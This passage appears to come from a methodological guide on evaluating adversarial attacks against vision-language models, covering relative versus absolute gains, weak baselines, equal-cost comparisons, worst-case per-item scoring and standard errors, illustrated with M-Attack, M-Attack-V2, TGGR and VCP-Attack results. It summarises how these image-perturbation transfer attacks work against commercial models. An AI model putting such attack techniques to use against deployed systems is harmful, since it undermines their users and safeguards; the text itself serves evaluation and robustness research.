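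gain in drop = (A₀ − A₁) / (C − A₀)

cut in the remaining score = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

The gain in drop is the number of extra points the new attack removes, divided by the drop that the baseline attack caused. The cut in the remaining score is the same number of points divided by the score the model still had under the baseline attack.

Both ratios have counterparts outside adversarial research. *Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews* (2019), a paper on predicting which software changes reviewers will accept, reports a "relative improvement" and a "normalized improvement". The first divides the gain by the old score, and the second divides it by the room the old score left for improvement. A five-point gain is therefore a normalized improvement of 25% if there were 20 points left to gain, and 50% if there were 10. If the drop is treated as the attack's score,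 with C as its maximum, relative improvement becomes the gain in drop and normalized improvement becomes the cut in the remaining score.

### Small gains and large percentages

Suppose a model has a clean score of 80, and two new attacks are each compared with a different baseline:

| | From 76 to 70 | From 30 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline drop | 4 points | 50 points |
| New drop | 10 points | 60 points |
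| Extra points lost | 6 points | 10 points |
| Gain in drop | +150% | +20% |
| Cut in the remaining score | 7.9% | 33% |

The attack that takes the score from 76 to 70 adds 6 points to an earlier drop of 4, a relative improvement of 150%, but leaves the model mostly working. The other attack adds 10 points to an earlier drop of 50, an improvement of only 20%. The first percentage is larger because the added points are divided by a much smaller earlier drop.

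A strong baseline attack also limits how large the gain in drop can be. The best possible attack would lower the score to zero, for a gain of A₀ / (C − A₀). If the baseline attack leaves a score of 30, the limit is 60%, so no attack could match the 150%. If it leaves a score of 76, the limit is 1,900%.

The gain in drop is undefined when the baseline attack leaves the score unchanged (A₀ = C), because the formula divides by zero. If the baseline attack raises the score from 80 to 81 and the new one lowers it from 80 to 75, the formula gives −600%, even though the new attack is better.

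The cut in the remaining score has the opposite bias. If one attack leaves a score of 2 and another leaves a score of 1, the cut is 50%, although the second attack lowers the score by only one more point. Like the relative drop, this ratio depends on where the scale's zero is.

### Attacks from different papers

The formulas assume that both attacks start from the same clean score. Suppose one paper's attack lowers a model's score from 80 to 50, while another paper's attack lowers a different model's score from 60 to 35.

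| | 80 to 50 | 60 to 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 30 points | 25 points |
| Relative drop | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Final score | 50 | 35 |

The attack that lowers the score from 80 to 50 has the larger absolute drop, while the attack that lowers it from 60 to 35 has the larger relative drop and the lower final score. We can't tell from these figures which attack is stronger, because the two were tested on different models.

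Comparing the 80-to-50 attack with the 60-to-35 attack requires a guess about what the first would do to the second model. If it again removed 30 points, the score would fall from 60 to 30, which is lower than 35. If it again removed 37.5% of the clean score, the score would fall to 37.5, which is higher than 35. The published figures are compatible with either result, so a fair comparison would require running both attacks on one model, with the same items and perturbation budget.

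A percentage improvement calculated across the two papers depends on which clean scores are used. If C = 80 for both attacks, the final scores of 50 and 35 give drops of 30 and 45 points, so the 60-to-35 attack's drop is 50% larger. If each drop is measured from its own paper's clean score, the drops are 30 and 25 points, and the same attack's drop is 17% smaller.

### Averaging percentage gains

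Papers often test attacks on several benchmarks or models and average the gains. Suppose a baseline attack and a new one cause these drops on three benchmarks with the same scale:

| | Baseline drop | New drop | Extra points | Gain in drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 300% |
| Benchmark 2 | 20 | 22 | 2 | 10% |
| Benchmark 3 | 40 | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Sum of drops | 61 | 68 | 7 | 11.5% |

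The average of the three percentages is 105%, and Benchmark 1 alone contributes 100 of those 105 percentage points. The attacks are nearly equal on the other two benchmarks, and the summed drop rises by only 11.5%. A paper could still use the average to say that the new attack more than doubles the damage on average.

The rise in the summed drop is also an average of the three gains, but weighted by each benchmark's baseline drop. Benchmark 1 has a weight of 1/61, compared with 1/3 in the plain average. The plain average is therefore most sensitive to the benchmark where the baseline attack lowered the score least. If the baseline drop on benchmark 1 had been 2 points instead of 1, the average gain would have been 38%, while the rise in the summed drop would have fallen only from 11.5% to 9.7%.

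Averaging percentages can make each of two attacks look better than the other. Suppose attack X lowers the scores on two benchmarks by 10 and 20 points, and attack Y lowers them by 20 and 10. Y's drop is 100% larger than X's on the first benchmark and 50% smaller on the second, so Y's average improvement over X is 25%. X's average improvement over Y is also 25%, although both attacks lower the scores by a total of 30 points.

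Averaging percentages keeps tests with larger scores from dominating. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022), which compares ways of showing which parts of an image a model relies on, averages relative differences for this reason. One of its tests usually gives values between 0.6 and 0.8, and the other often between 0.05 and 0.15.

Dividing by the old score, however, makes the other test dominate. A change of 0.02 is 3% of a score of 0.7 but 20% of a score of 0.1. For scores close to 1, the paper sometimes divides improvements by the difference between 1 and the old score instead. This keeps every result between −1 and 1, but it magnifies small changes near the top of the scale.

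### M-Attack-V2

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, a targeted transfer attack that matches small regions of the altered image to the attacker's target image. Zhao, Li and colleagues introduced its successor, M-Attack-V2, in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (February 2026). They found that M-Attack's gradients were nearly orthogonal from one step to the next, even when the regions overlapped heavily, which made the optimisation unstable. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several regions at each step and adds target images that resemble the original target.

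Targeted attacks like these have success rates instead of drops. With R₀ for the baseline attack's success rate and R₁ for the new attack's, in percent, the three measures become:

extra successes = R₁ − R₀

relative gain = (R₁ − R₀) / R₀

cut in failures = (R₁ − R₀) / (100 − R₀)

The abstract gives success rates on three commercial models. A revised version, dated October 2026, replaces those models with three newer ones. The last three columns below are calculated from the published rates.

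| Version and target model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | Extra successes | Relative gain | Cut in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: Claude 4.0 | 8% | 30% | 22 points | 275% | 24% |
| February: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 97% | 14 points | 17% | 82% |
| February: GPT-5 | 98% | 100% | 2 points | 2% | 100% |
| October: GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 21 points | 53% | 35% |
| October: GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 50% | 33% |
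| October: Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 12 points | 14% | 80% |

In the February results, the gain is largest on Claude 4.0 and smallest on GPT-5, both in points and in relative terms. The order reverses when improvement is measured as the percentage cut in failures. The 275% relative gain is on Claude 4.0, where the new attack still failed 70% of the time, and the 100% cut in failures on GPT-5 comes from a difference of two points.

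Averaging the relative gains would misrepresent how the results changed between versions. The average relative gain fell from 98% in February to 39% in October, but the average absolute gain rose from 12.7 to 17.7 percentage points. The relative gain calculated from the summed success rates also rose, from 20% to 32%. The average relative gain fell because no October model has a baseline success rate as low as 8%.

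Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem in both abstracts by giving the two success rates for each model. A reader who sees "from 8% to 30%" knows that M-Attack rarely succeeded on Claude 4.0 and that M-Attack-V2 still usually fails.

Their tests at smaller perturbation budgets show the same pattern within a single model. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra:

| ε | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | Extra successes | Relative gain | Cut in failures |
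|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4% | 13% | 9 points | 225% | 9% |
| 8/255 | 23% | 44% | 21 points | 91% | 27% |
| 16/255 | 40% | 68% | 28 points | 70% | 47% |

The relative gain is largest at 4/255, where Zhao and colleagues themselves describe every attack as weak on the GPT-6 models. As the budget grows, the relative gain shrinks while the other two measures rise. (Their main comparison gives M-Attack-V2 60% at 16/255 instead of 68%. With that figure, the gain is 20 points, or 50%.)

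The relative improvement also depends on what counts as a success. Zhao and colleagues also measured how often a model's response matched keywords that people had written for the target image. On GPT-6.1 Sol, M-Attack-V2 raised the success rate from 46% to 70% when a response had to match at least a quarter of the keywords, and from 6% to 16% when it had to match all of them. The stricter rule reduces the absolute gain from 24 percentage points to 10 but increases the relative gain from 52% to 167%.

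The size of the gain also depends on which older attack is the baseline. The abstract uses M-Attack, but FOA-Attack, which is also in the main comparison, did slightly better on all three October models. Its success rates were 45% on GPT-6.1 Sol, 44% on GPT-6 Astra and 87% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Over FOA-Attack, M-Attack-V2 gains 16 points on each GPT-6 model, a relative improvement of 36%, and 10 points on Claude, a relative improvement of 11%. MPCAttack, which uses a different set of surrogates, reached 98% on Claude, one point more than M-Attack-V2. When Zhao and colleagues added two similar surrogates to their set, M-Attack-V2 reached 99%.

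M-Attack-V2's largest gain in points over M-Attack is on GPT-6 Luna, a model the abstract leaves out. M-Attack succeeded on 24% of 100 image pairs and M-Attack-V2 on 76%, a gain of 52 points, or 217%. On 1,000 pairs the rates were 32% and 61%, a gain of 29 points, or 91%. M-Attack-V2 is clearly ahead in both tests, but it more than triples the success rate only in the smaller one.

### "Up to 14%"

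*Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports an improvement "of up to 14%" over state-of-the-art methods on GPT-4o. Its attack, TGGR, starts from a target caption and uses a generative model to make a matching target image. At each step, it calculates one gradient towards the caption and another towards the image. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the image gradient that opposes the caption, then combines what remains with the caption gradient.

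The strongest baseline in their table is M-Attack:

| Target model | M-Attack | TGGR | Extra successes | Relative gain | Cut in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 80% | 82% | 2 points | 2.5% | 10% |
| LLaVA-13B | 84% | 90% | 6 points | 7.1% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 96% | 14 points | 17.1% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 80% | 86% | 6 points | 7.5% | 30% |

The 14% is therefore in percentage points. A relative gain of 14% would have raised the success rate from 82% to 93.5%, not 96%. The loose wording understates the relative gain, so Huang and colleagues did not choose the more flattering unit.

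The phrase "up to" affects the reported improvement more than the choice of unit does. The 14-point gain is the largest among four models, and the average is 7 points. Huang and colleagues report similar improvements on open models such as LLaVA and BLIP-2, but the gains on those two are 6 and 2 points.

Another table in the paper breaks down the 14-point gain on GPT-4o. Adding the caption and image gradients together raised the success rate from 82% to 92%, and removing the conflicting part raised it to 96%. Huang and colleagues print these gains as "+10%" and "+4%", but they are percentage points, so they add up to the total. The corresponding relative gains, 12.2% and 4.3%, add up to only 16.5%, so they have to be multiplied (1.122 × 1.043) to give the full 17.1%. Most of the gain came before the conflict-removal step that gives TGGR its name, which matters for judging the paper's main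 idea.

The relative gain for the same TGGR result would be far larger against AttackVLM, the oldest method in the comparison, which succeeded on 0%, 4% or 6% of images on GPT-4o, depending on the surrogate. TGGR's 96% is a relative gain of 1,500% over the 6% version and 2,300% over the 4% version. The relative gain over the 0% version is undefined. The gains in percentage points are similar, at 90, 92 and 96.

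M-Attack's 82% is also lower than the success rate of over 90% on GPT-4o that *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* reports. Against a baseline of 90%, TGGR would gain 6 points, or 6.7%. Huang and colleagues generated their target images from captions, which may make the task harder, so the lower figure need not be a mistake. But the 14-point gain applies only to their test.

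Huang and colleagues seem to have calculated their success rates from fewer than the 200 clean images they say they selected. With 200 images, success rates could vary in steps of half a point, but all 28 rates in their main table are even numbers. That would be very unlikely with 200 images, whereas 50 images would always give even numbers. If they used 50 images, the 14 points on GPT-4o correspond to seven images and the 2 points on BLIP-2 to one.

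### When a relative figure is informative

A relative gain can be more informative than a gain in points when an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying new images. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the average number of attempts needed is 1 divided by the success rate. M-Attack would need about 12.5 attempts on Claude 4.0, and M-Attack-V2 about 3.3. This difference isn't obvious from the gain of 22 points, but the relative gain of 275% means that each attempt is 3.75 times as likely to succeed. On GPT-5, the average falls only from 1.02 attempts to 1.

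The reduction in failures may matter more to someone who relies on the model to resist attacks. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, M-Attack failed on 15% of images and M-Attack-V2 on 3%, a reduction of four-fifths. The success rate rose by 12 points, compared with 21 points on GPT-6.1 Sol, but the largest possible gain on Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 15 points.

*Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) argues more generally for relative change. In large online experiments, researchers measure thousands of quantities of very different sizes, so absolute changes are hard to compare. The paper therefore divides each change by the control group's average and calls the result a more robust measure of a treatment's effect.

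That argument applies better to measures that divide by a clean score than to the gain in drop. Dividing by a clean score resembles dividing by a control group's average, and a clean score is usually well above zero. The gain in drop divides by the difference between two scores, which can be close to zero even when both scores are high. The online experiments also had hundreds of thousands of samples, while the main M-Attack-V2 tests used 100 image pairs.

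The gain in drop is much less sensitive to errors in the baseline score when the baseline attack is strong. In the earlier example with a clean score of 80, a one-point error in the baseline score of 30 would change the gain from 20% to about 18% or 22%. The same error in the baseline score of 76 would change the gain from 150% to 100% or about 233%.

Even with a strong baseline, both attacks need to start from the same clean score, and the paper needs to report the scores. With a clean score of 80, a 20% improvement could mean that the attacked score fell from 30 to 20 or from 70 to 68. Readers can't recover these scores from the percentage alone, but if they have C, A₀ and A₁, they can calculate all three measures and choose the one that fits the question.

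Papers can also use a separate symbol for each of the two kinds of difference. *Anagent For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis* (2026), a paper on AI systems that interpret scientific tables and figures, does this.

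## Weak baseline attacks and unequal test conditions

A new attack can beat a baseline attack by a wide margin simply because the researchers ran the baseline badly. Suppose a model has a clean score of 80 and a new attack lowers it to 25. If the baseline lowers it to 30 with well-chosen settings, the new attack leads by 5 points. If poor settings leave the baseline at 50, the lead grows to 25 points, even though the new attack hasn't changed.

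Researchers can weaken a baseline without meaning to. They adjust their own attack until it works, but often run the baseline with settings that its designers chose for other models. Carlini and colleagues urge people who propose a defence to try as hard as possible to break it. People who propose an attack should try equally hard to make the baseline succeed.

### How a baseline attack becomes weak

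Most ways of weakening an attack leave the model's score under attack too high. The simplest is to stop early, because PGD and similar attacks improve the altered image a little at each step. M-Attack takes 300 steps by default, and according to *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, 200 more improved its results by about 10% on Gemini and Claude. A later paper that runs M-Attack for 300 steps follows the original settings, but its baseline may still be weaker than it could be.

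A badly chosen step size weakens an attack. If each step moves a pixel value by 0.1/255, then 50 steps can't move it by more than 5/255, and most of a 16/255 budget goes unused. Steps that are too large can overshoot good solutions. M-Attack generally uses a step of 1/255 but used 0.75/255 in its main tests on Claude 3.5, so a researcher who copies only the general setting runs a slightly different attack on that model. Carlini and colleagues warn that settings like these can change success rates by an order of magnitude.

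The loss may also suit a different task, which may be why plain APGD lowered LLaVA's VQA v2 score much less than an ensemble of attacks did in experiments by Malik and colleagues. In a transfer attack, the loss can be a poor guide to success on the target models even when the optimisation goes well. M-Attack's designers found that matching the whole altered image to the whole target image gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the target models. Tuning a baseline by its loss on the surrogates could therefore make it weaker.

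The success of a transfer attack also depends on which surrogates it uses. M-Attack uses three versions of CLIP, and its designers report a 40% reduction in performance with only one. They compared it with AttackVLM, which uses one surrogate at a time, so some of M-Attack's lead probably comes from the extra surrogates. Newer surrogates don't always help. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPCAttack, which combines CLIP with two other kinds of model. Replacing CLIP with the newer SigLIP2 made the attack transfer less well.

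A smaller perturbation budget can weaken a baseline even more. M-Attack succeeded against Gemini 2.0 on 78% of images at ε = 16/255, but on 46% at 8/255 and 11% at 4/255. If a paper tested its own attack at 16/255 but copied M-Attack's result from 8/255, the comparison would understate M-Attack's success rate by 32 percentage points.

Changing the rule for what counts as a successful attack can greatly change a baseline's success rate, even though the model's answers, and so its attacked score, stay the same. In its designers' tests, which required a similarity above 0.3, M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 95% of images. Li, Xu and colleagues ran it with its original settings but required a similarity above 0.5, and it succeeded on 57.6%. They also used 1,000 images instead of 100, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

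### Comparing attacks at equal cost

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) identifies three gaps in the standards for comparing attacks. Papers use different target models and measures, such as the success rate at one perturbation budget or the median perturbation needed to fool a model. Public libraries often contain rewritten versions of attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. Some attacks get more computation than others, for example through restarts or a search for good settings.

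To make comparisons fairer, AttackBench runs every attack on the same models and data with the same limit on computation. It counts forward passes, in which the model processes an image, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. A basic PGD step needs one of each, so a limit of 2,000 passes would allow one run of 1,000 steps or ten runs of 100. Restarts and searches for better settings count toward the limit. AttackBench also keeps the best altered image found within the limit, while many libraries return the last one, which may be worse.

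AttackBench plots a model's accuracy under each attack against the perturbation budget. It then combines the results of all the attacks into a second curve, which shows the lowest accuracy they reached at each budget. An attack's optimality is 100% if its own curve coincides with the combined one, and falls as the area between them grows. AttackBench ranks attacks by their optimality averaged over models.

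Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks on nine image classifiers, using two datasets. Only a small group of attacks, including APGD, consistently came close to the combined curve. But APGD's result depended heavily on the implementation. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, its optimality was 90.9% with the AdvLib library's version and 26% with the ART library's version. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A researcher who used the ART version as a baseline could report a large improvement over APGD after beating only that implementation.

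An optimality of 26% does not mean that the attack fooled the classifiers on 26% of images. The figure is also provisional, because a stronger attack would lower the combined curve and reduce the existing attacks' optimality scores. Attacks given the same number of passes can still differ in running time. APGD took longer to run than PDPGD, another of the leading attacks, especially on larger images.

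AttackBench tests attacks that use the target classifier's own gradients. In transfer attacks on vision-language models, one pass through a large surrogate can cost much more than one through a small surrogate, so running time may be a fairer limit. Zhao, Du and colleagues, in *VCP-Attack*, give enough information for such a comparison. Their attack uses eight surrogates by default. These are the times for 1,000 images on one H100 graphics processor, with average success rates on seven open models:

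| Attack | Time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 31.8 hours | 71.89% |
| FOA-Attack | 40.2 hours | 70.94% |
| VCP-Attack, 4 surrogates | 20.3 hours | 87.64% |
| VCP-Attack, 6 surrogates | 30.7 hours | 93.11% |
| VCP-Attack, 8 surrogates | 57.2 hours | 94.20% |

The default version of VCP-Attack took almost twice as long as M-Attack. The version with six surrogates took slightly less time than M-Attack and still led by 21 points, so extra running time doesn't explain the lead. Better surrogates might explain part of it, since M-Attack's recommended settings use three CLIP models and VCP-Attack uses a larger, different set. Running M-Attack with VCP-Attack's surrogates would show how much they contribute.

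### One budget or a whole curve

The ranking of two attacks can change with the perturbation budget, even when researchers run both correctly. In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared two attacks on image classifiers. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) is nearly the same as PGD. The Momentum Iterative Attack (MIA) adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier steps. On CIFAR-10, MIA had the higher success rate at smaller budgets and BIM at larger ones. Two papers that each tested a different budget could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which attack is stronger.

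The BIM and MIA curves crossed where both attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so BIM's lead beyond that point must have been small. Wu and colleagues took their attacks from public code libraries, including ART, so some of the differences they found may come from how the attacks were implemented.

M-Attack's results on Claude 3.5 show a similar pattern. AnyAttack, an older attack, succeeded on 2% of images at ε = 4/255 and 6% at 8/255, while M-Attack succeeded on 1% and 5%. At 16/255, M-Attack led by 29% to 23%. The test used 100 images, so AnyAttack's leads at the smaller budgets amount to one image each and may be due to chance. Still, M-Attack had an advantage only at the largest of the three budgets, and testing at that budget alone would not have revealed this.

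Wu and colleagues recommend comparing the areas under the curves. They divide the range of budgets into equal parts, try several settings of each attack, and keep the best result in each part. This measures each attack at its best settings for every budget, on the assumption that a real attacker would know how to choose them.

Attacks with equal areas under the curve can still differ in an important way. Suppose one attack's success rate rises in a straight line from 40% at 4/255 to 60% at 16/255, while another's rises in a straight line from 20% to 80%. The areas are equal, but the first attack is better at 4/255 and the second is better at 16/255. The area also depends on the range the researcher chooses, so a paper that reports it should print the curves too.

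### M-Attack and FOA-Attack in two papers

M-Attack and FOA-Attack are common baselines, but their success rates vary widely between papers. Zhao, Li and colleagues, who developed M-Attack-V2, report 98% for M-Attack on GPT-5. Li, Xu and colleagues report 67.6% for the same attack and model on one set of images and 9.82% on another.

The averages differ just as much. Li, Xu and colleagues report 8.35% for M-Attack and 9.78% for FOA-Attack on closed models, whose weights are not public. Zhao, Du and colleagues report 71.89% and 70.94%. Both teams say they used the baselines' original settings, so careless tuning is not the obvious explanation.

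The higher pair of figures comes from open models, so it should not be set directly against the lower pair. Other tests in the two papers allow closer comparisons:

| New attack in the paper | Test | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPCAttack | Flickr30K images, four closed models | 8.35% | 9.78% |
| MPCAttack | ImageNet images, the same closed models | 44.48% | 47.73% |
| MPCAttack | ImageNet images, four open models | 44.08% | 48.60% |
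| VCP-Attack | Three newer closed models | 55.80% | 53.53% |
| VCP-Attack | Seven open models | 71.89% | 70.94% |

Switching from Flickr30K to ImageNet raised M-Attack's average by 36 points, more than half of the gap between 8.35% and 71.89%. The target models and the similarity threshold of 0.5 stayed the same, but the images changed, and so did the text that the judge compared with the model's answer. For Flickr30K, that text was captions written by people, while for ImageNet it was the target model's own description of the attacker's target image.

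Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that the human captions lowered the success rate because each image has five, written from different perspectives. They used 1,000 images, but all the targeted success rates on Flickr30K are multiples of 0.02%, or one in 5,000, so they may have scored each answer against all five captions separately. If so, an attack that matched exactly one caption for every image would have a success rate of only 20%.

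The captions can't be the whole explanation, because M-Attack did better on Claude 3.5 with Flickr30K (8.88%) than with ImageNet (3.5%). The images may also have mattered.

Zhao, Du and colleagues use a different success rule. Their judge, a language model, reads the target model's caption and chooses whether it is closer in meaning to the original image or to the attacker's target. The judge does this twice, with the options in opposite orders, and the attack succeeds only if the judge chooses the target both times. An attack can therefore succeed even if the caption doesn't closely resemble the target. A judge that picked at random would record a success 25% of the time. By contrast, one ineffective attack in Li, Xu and colleagues' ImageNet test succeeded on about 0.1% of images, so chance produces almost no successes under their threshold.

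The choice of models also matters. Zhao, Du and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while Li, Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0. M-Attack's 3.5% on Claude 3.5 lowers its ImageNet average to 44.5%. Without that model, the average would be 58.1%, slightly above the 55.8% that Zhao, Du and colleagues report for closed models. The remaining difference between the two papers' closed-model results could come from the mix of models, the success rule or both.

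The two papers also differ on which baseline is stronger. FOA-Attack beat M-Attack in all 16 of Li, Xu and colleagues' targeted tests, each on one model and one set of images. In the VCP-Attack paper, M-Attack has the higher average, by 1.0 point on open models and 2.3 points on closed ones. Two attacks this close could easily swap ranks under another rule or with other target models, so the reversal doesn't show that either team made a mistake.

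VCP-Attack and MPCAttack can't be ranked from their papers' results. On closed models, VCP-Attack averaged 75.33% success on ImageNet and MPCAttack averaged 63.38%, but M-Attack also did better in the VCP-Attack paper than in the MPCAttack paper, so the gap may partly reflect different test conditions. Applying both papers' success rules to the same saved answers would separate the effect of the rule from that of the models and images.

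### Checking whether an attack is strong enough

A stronger attack might succeed where a weaker one fails, so a model's score under a given attack is an upper limit on its score under the strongest possible attack. The measured drop is therefore a lower limit on the largest possible drop. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues say that if a defence's reported accuracy was 99% and a later attack cut it to 80%, other papers should cite the 80%.

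Several checks recommended for testing defences work equally well on a baseline attack. One is that success should rise with ε, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. The erratic Llama results in the experiment by Fox and colleagues fail this check. AttackVLM's results on GPT-4o are also suspicious, with success rates of 2%, 1% and 2% at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The rule is less strict for transfer attacks, since a change that works better on the surrogates may not work better on the target. Still, a flat curve near zero suggests that AttackVLM had almost no effect on GPT-4o, so beating it there is weak evidence that a new attack is strong.

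An attack with an unlimited budget should defeat the model completely, because the attacker can at least replace the image with one that has a different right answer. Carlini and colleagues point out that a budget of half the pixel range is enough to turn any image solid grey, which leaves the model to guess. LLaVA still scored 51.4% when Fox and colleagues put no limit on the pixel changes, so PGD very probably missed stronger attacks. A score of zero may be impossible on some benchmarks, however, because a model that ignores the image gives the same answer however the attacker changes it.

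Doubling an attack's steps should not raise its success rate. If it does, the attack needs more steps, until the results level off. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on image classifiers at ε = 8/255 generally need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, depending on the dataset, though some cases have needed a million. They also suggest trying at least ten random starting points. A white-box attack should succeed more often than a transfer attack or random noise, since an attacker with the model's weights could use those methods too.

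Passing these checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn against following it without thinking about the model under test.

### Taking the worst attack for each item

Different attacks often succeed on different items. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend finding the most harmful attack for each item before averaging. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly on clean images, and two attacks use the same budget:

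| Question | Attack A | Attack B | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chairs are there? | wrong | right | wrong |
| What colour is the wall? | right | wrong | wrong |
| Is there a dog? | right | right | right |
| Score | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Each attack lowers the score by 33.3 points, so a paper that reports only the stronger attack would give an attacked score of 66.7%. But an attacker could use A on the chairs and B on the wall, which would lower the score to 33.3%. Write sᵢ(a) for the model's score on item i under attack a, and n for the number of items. The two ways of combining the results are:

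score under the best single attack = minₐ [(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(a)]

worst-case score per item = (1/n) Σᵢ [minₐ sᵢ(a)]

The worst-case score cannot be higher than the score under the best single attack. The same formula works for partial credit if each item gets its lowest credit under any attack, instead of being marked wrong. Researchers should also include the clean image as an option, because an attacker can always leave an image alone. This prevents attacks that accidentally correct a wrong answer from raising the attacked score.

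Scoring each item this way also shows whether a new attack adds anything to the old ones. With A as the baseline and B as the new attack, B adds something because it breaks a question that A could not, even though its average is no better than A's. An attack that broke only the chair question, which A already breaks, would have the same average as B but add nothing.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend the per-item score for comparing two defended models, because one model may do better under attack A and the other under attack B. All the attacks must follow the same threat model, or the per-item minimum will favour the attack with the loosest limits.

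The minimum can also exaggerate the damage when a model's answers vary by chance. If a model gets a question wrong 10% of the time whatever the image, it has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten independent runs. Before counting such a question as broken, researchers can run the model again on the winning attack's image and check that it gets the question wrong more often than on the clean image.

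## Reporting results and their uncertainty

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats these questions as a random draw from an unlimited pool, so a benchmark score is an estimate of the score on the whole pool. The drop under attack is also an estimate, and a different set of 500 questions would give a somewhat different drop, even with the same model and attack.

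### The standard error of a drop

The standard error is the typical size of this sampling error. An interval extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the pool's true value in about 95% of samples.

For a drop, the calculation starts with the individual items. Subtracting each item's attacked result from its clean result gives 1 if the attack made the answer wrong, −1 if it corrected the answer, and 0 if neither happened. With b answers made wrong and c corrected among n items:

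variance of the drop = [(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n

The standard error is the square root of the variance. In the earlier 1,000-item example, b was 220 and c was 40, so the drop of 18.0 points has a standard error of 1.5 points and a 95% interval of about 15.0 to 21.0.

The paired calculation is more precise because a question that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the other, so much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels. Someone who has only the two scores, 70.0% and 52.0%, might instead treat them as results from separate sets of questions and add their variances, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Matching the paired precision without pairing would take about 2,000 items per run.

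Pairing doesn't always shrink the standard error. If the attack had broken 480 answers and corrected 300, the scores would be the same but the standard error would be 2.7 points. If it had broken 180 and corrected none, the standard error would be 1.2 points. A paper therefore needs to report how many answers the attack broke (b) and how many it corrected (c), or an interval calculated from them.

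Fox and colleagues give a margin of 3 to 4 points for 500 questions, but that margin applies to a single score, and they report no intervals for the drops in score. At ε = 2/255, LLaVA lost 7.0 points, a net loss of 35 correct answers. If the attack turned no wrong answers into right ones, the interval for this drop is 4.8 to 9.2 points, and any such corrections would widen it. Llama lost 6.6 points, or 33 questions. The two-question difference is too small to support calling Llama more robust at this budget.

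The formula also fails when very few items change. If no items change, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though another sample could turn out differently. An exact sign test works better with small counts. On GPT-5, for example, M-Attack succeeded on 98 of 100 images and M-Attack-V2 on all 100, so the attacks differ on two images, both in favour of M-Attack-V2. If each image were equally likely to favour either attack, the two images would favour the same attack half the time.

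### Repeated images and random answers

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but VQA v2 has more than a million questions about some 200,000 images. An attack that ruins one photograph may cause the model to get every question about it wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this kind of dependence. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. For image benchmarks, the equivalent is to treat all the questions about a photograph as one cluster.

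Random variation in a model's answers adds to the error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The spread across ten runs of a model on the same items reflects only prediction noise. Averaging the ten answers to each item reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

Averaging can greatly reduce the difference needed for statistical significance. For two models that score around 50% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that this difference is 11 points without pairing and 8 with pairing. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. These figures come from comparisons between models, so they may not carry over to one model with and without an attack. An attack that starts from random noise adds another source of variation, which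 researchers can measure by rerunning the attack.

Papers often leave out these sources of uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

### Intervals for ratios

The gain in drop is the extra drop a new attack causes, divided by the baseline attack's drop. It is much less stable than the drops themselves. Suppose a baseline attack changes 30 of 500 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Its drop is 4.0 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 6.5. If a new attack lowers the score by 10 points, the gain is (10 − 4) / 4, or 150%.

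If we treat the 10 points as exact, only the baseline drop is uncertain. The gain is about 55% if the true baseline drop is 6.5 points and about 550% if it is 1.5. The interval is also lopsided, with its upper limit 400 percentage points above the estimate and its lower limit only 95 below.

If the baseline attack had broken 25 answers and corrected 15, its drop would be 2.0 points, with an interval of about −0.5 to 4.5. The gain would then have no upper limit, because the baseline drop could be arbitrarily close to zero. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits, explains that this happens whenever the denominator is not significantly different from zero. Sometimes the data still rule out a range of values, and here the true gain is unlikely to lie between zero and about 120%. If the numerator is also close to zero, the data may not rule out any values.

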